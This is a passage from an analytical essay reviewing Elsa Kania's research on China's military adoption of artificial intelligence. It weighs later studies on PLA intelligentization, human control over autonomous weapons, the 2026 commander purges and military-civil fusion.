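The closest remark in the official transcript is more guarded. Kania says "it does appear" that the PLA has "perhaps" been more inclined to try leapfrogging, partly because it has fewer old systems. The newspaper's version turns this tentative judgement about behaviour into a plain statement about motive. The difference is small, but someone who read only the article would think Kania was surer than she was.

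### The arms-race objection

Work like Kania's can intensify the rivalry it describes. Americans who read that China intends to overtake them may rush to build weapons, and Chinese officers may see those weapons as a reason to rush too.

Kania's own research contains an example in the Third Offset Strategy, which by her account seems to have encouraged the PLA to move faster.

Ding made part of the objection at the hearing. He wanted Washington to stop treating "supremacy over China" as the goal and to work on reducing the risk of accidents. He was criticizing the wider literature and did not name Kania as a source of the hype. In writing, he used Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* as his example.

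McDevitt asked what the United States could learn from its response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Ding said that Americans had overestimated Soviet technology and that their response might have raised the risk of miscalculation and war. He also credited the response with producing the agency that became DARPA. Kania said that China had arguably had its own Sputnik moment when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and she hoped that the United States could still "mobilize and learn the right lessons".

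Kania warned the commission that uncertainty about military AI can drive an arms race when each side assumes the worst. AI often improves weapons that already exist, she said, which makes the military balance hard to measure. She had seen Chinese assessments that overestimated American capabilities and American assessments that overestimated China's. Because of this risk, she wanted more work on making military AI safe and reliable.

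Kania thought that American strategists paid less attention to Chinese research than the PLA paid to American plans, and she wrote in her statement that her work was mainly meant to improve the Americans' understanding. This suggests a further defence: if ignorance makes each side imagine the worst, accurate reporting could calm fears as well as raise them. She also recalled that when she began her research, most specialists were deeply sceptical that China could innovate. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler added that the US government had misjudged how fast China could modernize its military.

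This is a good defence of studying the PLA, but a weaker defence of some of Kania's advice. In the same testimony she urged the United States to contest leadership in strategic technologies and invest in future weapons. Those steps may be justified, but a Chinese officer could use them to argue for a larger budget, as PLA writers had used the Third Offset. Her defence also depends on readers noticing her caveats, but Borgeas had called military-civil fusion "seamless" in her presence.

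## Objections, later evidence and Kania's later writings

Since the 2019 hearing, other researchers have tested the claims behind Kania's warnings, and she has changed her own position on several of them.

### Do PLA writings show what the PLA will do?

A Chinese officer can publish an essay on intelligentized warfare without any unit buying a new system or training differently. CSET warns that analysts who rely on official plans and leaders' statements are open to the objection that such statements are "cheap talk". The objection applies to much of the material Kania used in 2017, and she did not say how she chose her texts.

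Two later studies did explain how they chose their sources. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), Pollpeter and Kerrigan of the American research organization CNA analysed 52 articles from six Chinese media outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA. They searched for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" in articles published from 18 October 2017, the day Xi called for faster intelligentization, to 1 December 2020, then sorted the results by theme. Three-quarters of the articles came from publishers affiliated with the PLA.

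Most of the writers never defined intelligent warfare, and they disagreed about how it would work. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had no official understanding of the concept yet, and that its doctrine would probably have to wait until it did. This supports the cautious footnotes of Kania's 2017 report better than its more confident main text. The survey also partly supports her account of the singularity by showing that Chen Hanghui was not alone. A minority of writers expected machines to replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex.

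The sample probably exaggerates Chinese enthusiasm. Xi had just endorsed intelligentization, and officers who thought it overrated had little reason to write about it. The search terms also favoured writers who had taken up his vocabulary.

For a 2024 CSET study, Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. These writers worried about collecting and managing military data, building good sensors, and keeping communications working in an intense war. They also thought the PLA's technical standards and testing were too weak. Many feared that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a conflict. Yet they generally believed AI gave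 China a unique chance to catch up with the United States.

Complaints like these are better evidence than boasts, because a Chinese author who criticizes the PLA takes a professional risk. Because of that risk, Bresnick counted a recommendation as a sign of weakness even if the author named no current problem. That is sensible, but it may overcount weaknesses, since an engineer who calls for better sensors may simply be seeking research funding. Bresnick also acknowledges that the authors he studied may not know about the PLA's newest systems.

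By 2021, Kania had written that her understanding of intelligentization had evolved since her first testimony in February 2017, and that PLA writers used the word inconsistently. She had also cautioned that she did not consider Chen's essay official or entirely authoritative, though she believed that similar views recurred in more authoritative sources.

Her dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, contains a fuller answer to the "cheap talk" objection. She argues that ideas about technology in future war have driven changes in how the PLA commands its forces. Networks of officers and scientists develop these ideas in response to guidance from the leadership. She thinks this explains the changes better than strategic culture, relations between the Party and the army, organizational habits or imitation of foreign militaries. If she is right, essays and seminars are often an early stage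 of reform, so they are worth reading as forecasts.

The history of computerized command offers a precedent. According to Kania's *Command Confrontation* (2025), Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in China's missile force in 1973, and the Central Military Commission decided to extend it to the whole military in 1978. The idea led to real equipment, but the systems shared information poorly, and the PLA did not put more emphasis on common standards until the early 2000s, about thirty years after the pilot was approved. The history of a successful reform also can't show how many other fashionable ideas the PLA dropped.

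Purchases are better evidence of what the PLA wants than essays are, because they cost money. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) studied the PLA's purchases to learn how it was adopting AI. CSET lists purchases for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, navigation and target recognition. Most of these systems would help officers and technicians with work they already do. A contract shows that the PLA wanted a product, but not that the product worked or reached a combat unit.

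There is still little evidence of systems in service. In April 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met the definition of an "AI weapon" in the PLA's own dictionary. Five years later, she cited War Skull (战颅), decision-support software from the National University of Defense Technology. Developers had tested such software in wargames, and the PLA had reportedly begun to use it in operations. In *China's Military Bet on the Future* (Minnich, 2025), Kania said that there was hype "but also real progress", and that the balance varied by technology.

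The best recent evidence from outside Chinese texts is *Peace Disease*, a November 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines who had dealt directly with the PLA. They found that the PLA had improved in almost every area, but thought it could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and striking targets that nobody planned for, such as a missile launcher that has just moved. Faster processing of sensor data should help with this task, so the finding suggests that any AI now in service has not solved it.

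Jones and colleagues also describe how corruption could weaken the force through falsified training certificates, maintenance records and proficiency reports. AI software trained on such records would give wrong estimates of what Chinese units can do. Jones and colleagues set out to examine weaknesses, so their report is not a balanced measure of Chinese strength. In addition, their interviewees serve in militaries that might have to fight the PLA.

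### Will the PLA hand decisions to machines?

Kania has more than once revised her view of whether the PLA would keep people in the loop. In 2017, she wrote that the PLA could prove less averse than the US military to removing them. By April 2020, she saw "no clear evidence" that it was more inclined to do so than other militaries. She expected the PLA to keep people in or on the loop in the near term, mostly because the technology was not good enough to do without them. She warned that concern for speed could override concern for safety if human involvement became a liability in combat. The exception was nuclear weapons, where she was all but certain that Xi Jinping would remain in the loop for the foreseeable future.

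In June 2025, Kania again drew a contrast with the West, writing that the PLA's approach had been relatively pragmatic and had not treated traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement. This is compatible with her 2020 view, which concerned evidence of what the PLA was doing. If a military keeps officers in the loop only because its software is unreliable, it has less reason to keep them there once the software improves.

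By then, PLA researchers were also studying large language models for command. Hu Xiaofeng, the wargaming expert, suggested using ChatGPT-like systems for data analysis and decision support, and other researchers proposed command systems with several AI agents. Writers in the *PLA Daily* had already warned in 2022 of a "cocoon room effect", in which an algorithm shows a commander more and more of the same kind of information. The commander would keep the formal power to decide but would see little that challenged the software's output.

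China's official position on autonomous weapons places few limits on the PLA. In April 2018, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They defined such a weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human control for its entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Kania points out that no military seems to want a weapon that nobody can switch off. The US Department of Defense's much broader definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. That includes a drone that searches for radars and attacks them by itself, which the Chinese ban would not cover if an operator could call the drone back.

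The difference in definitions does not show that Washington is more restrained in practice. The American directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them, and Kania wrote that the major militaries were unwilling to accept any serious constraints on developing them. In 2020 she knew of no Chinese equivalent to the directive, so the contrast she could document was that, of the two governments, only Washington had published its rules.

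American officials have claimed more than this evidence supports. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body, warned that China might "not be constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the American military. But the Chinese authors Bresnick read worried about testing, and those in the CNA survey raised questions about civilian deaths and who would answer for a machine's actions. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most of the writers they studied wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, with looser control over machines in tactical combat. These concerns are not binding rules, but they suggest that Chinese officers are not indifferent to the risks.

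A much larger study had similar results. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim counted those that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, in operations that use AI. The number rose 240%, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number of articles about AI rose 160%, from 967 to 2,513.

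The assurances about commanders therefore grew faster than AI coverage as a whole. But the fairest comparison is with articles that link AI to command, which roughly tripled. The assurances rose only slightly faster, by a factor of 3.4, so the newspaper mostly kept up its usual message as it wrote more about the subject. The *PLA Daily* published about 17,000 articles a year on average, so 153 is less than 1% of its output.

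Lim relied on keywords and nearby phrases, and nobody classified the articles by hand. One of the phrases was "human-in-the-loop", which could also appear in an article that merely describes the American debate. The counts measure how often the newspaper used certain language but are weaker evidence of what each article argued.

The *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its articles show which positions the institution is willing to authorize and repeat. They cannot show what officers privately believe, what a classified program does, or whether a commander would overrule the software in battle. Lim calls the assurances evidence "not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment". Even "commitment" may be slightly too strong, since a newspaper can easily change its line.

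Still, the newspaper's articles can be early signs of real decisions. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reviewed *PLA Daily* issues from the months before a purge of senior commanders in January 2026. It concluded that people who read the paper daily would probably have been less surprised by the purge than others. It also admitted that hindsight makes it easy to find confirmation in every article.

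On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had made his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field. The PLA was losing experienced commanders at the same time as it was insisting that AI could not replace them.

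Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the interest in AI, since Xi hopes that machines will make up for what the commanders lack. Kania had similarly argued in 2017 that AI appealed to leaders who doubted their subordinates. The theory is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The PLA's well-known phrase "five incapables" (五个不会) describes officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed using AI to compensate for such failings, though the writers may have been too tactful to suggest it.

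The purge is a harder test for Kania's dissertation, which disputes the common view that Party control makes the PLA too rigid to innovate. She argues that PLA leaders balance control and autonomy according to the risks, so a centrally controlled force can still allow initiative in combat. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, is more doubtful. PLA doctrine prescribes "mission command", in which a senior officer sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it, but Wirth finds that Xi's concentration of power and insistence on Party discipline work against it. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) similarly reports that some PLA researchers call for mission command while Beijing prefers central control.

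The purge strengthens the doubters' case, because officers who have watched their superiors fall may be less willing to act without orders. But it happened at the very top, so it does not show how much freedom a ship's captain or brigade commander has. Kania had already told Minnich in July 2025 that strategic decisions ended with Xi, and that this could become a bottleneck in a complex crisis. Software that speeds up a staff's work would not remove that bottleneck if decisions still had to wait for Xi.

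### Does military-civil fusion give China an advantage?

In 2017, Kania treated military-civil fusion as one of China's main strengths, but by 2021 she was correcting people who thought it had already succeeded. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), which she wrote with Lorand Laskai, describes the "fusion" as "primarily aspirational". Chinese leaders had pursued similar policies since the 1980s with limited results. Kania and Laskai repeated her 2019 argument that Xi's personal attention to the policy was a sign of trouble.

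Kania and Laskai also rejected the claim, often made by American politicians, that Chinese law required companies to share technology with the military. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had both said this, but Kania and Laskai found no such law. China's legislature had put a law to promote fusion on its agenda by 2012 and introduced a draft by 2018, but in 2023 Kania still described the effort as apparently stalled.

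Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from under 1% in 2010. Since 2015, China had created more than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion, with planned funding of over $68.5 billion. But some funds apparently did not spend all they raised, and others may have claimed more than they had.

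Kania and Laskai also reversed part of Kania's earlier comparison with the United States. In 2017, she had worried that American technology companies might refuse to work with the Pentagon. By 2021, Amazon and Microsoft were competing for the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract, while Chinese rules kept companies with foreign investors from getting licences for defence work. Chinese experts regarded the United States as the country with the most complete military-civil fusion.

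CSET's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts* argues the opposite. It cites a Reuters report that BGI, the world's largest genomics company, was working with the Chinese military and had probably given it access to foreign genetic data. It also quotes a former senior CIA official who said that companies such as Tencent help China's security services whenever they need it.

Kania and Laskai accept that the Party can force a company to hand something over, but they doubt that force can sustain years of cooperation. They also note that companies sometimes resist. When regulators demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it first hesitated and then supplied the data on paper. The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of help. Pressure may be enough to obtain a database, and a genetic database could be very valuable, but pressure is a poor way to build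 a complex weapon that needs thousands of willing suppliers.

By April 2023, Kania was more impressed by military-civil fusion. In her testimony to the USCC, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), she judged that the policy's scope and scale were "probably on track to exceed comparable American initiatives". One example was a PLA office, apparently modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, that looks for useful commercial technology. It started in Shenzhen and later set up units in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi. The PLA's Rocket Force had also sponsored an AI image-recognition contest, and this technology could help automate targeting.

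The policy's scope and scale show how much effort China was making, but Kania still called it "incomplete and aspirational". She expected more waste and duplication than Americans would tolerate, and thought corruption would persist. She described her evidence that more companies were taking part as anecdotal and incomplete. About 1,000 private companies held a weapons research and production licence in 2016, and an estimated 2,300 held a different military permit in 2018, so the two figures do not show growth.

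In 2025, Kania told Minnich that China had seen "greater attempts and greater success" in helping start-ups sell to the PLA. Her examples that year included Starsee, which promotes software for matching weapons to targets, and Utenet, which markets a military language model. Much of the public evidence on such companies is their own advertising, which shows that they want military customers but not how much they sell to them.

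Her case is strongest for drones, because the civilian and military products are so similar. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used Chinese drones, many of them sold mainly for commercial purposes. Kania told Minnich that the balance in unmanned systems might be tilting towards China, partly because its factories can produce so many. In 2023, she had reported much less progress in more traditional parts of the defence industry.
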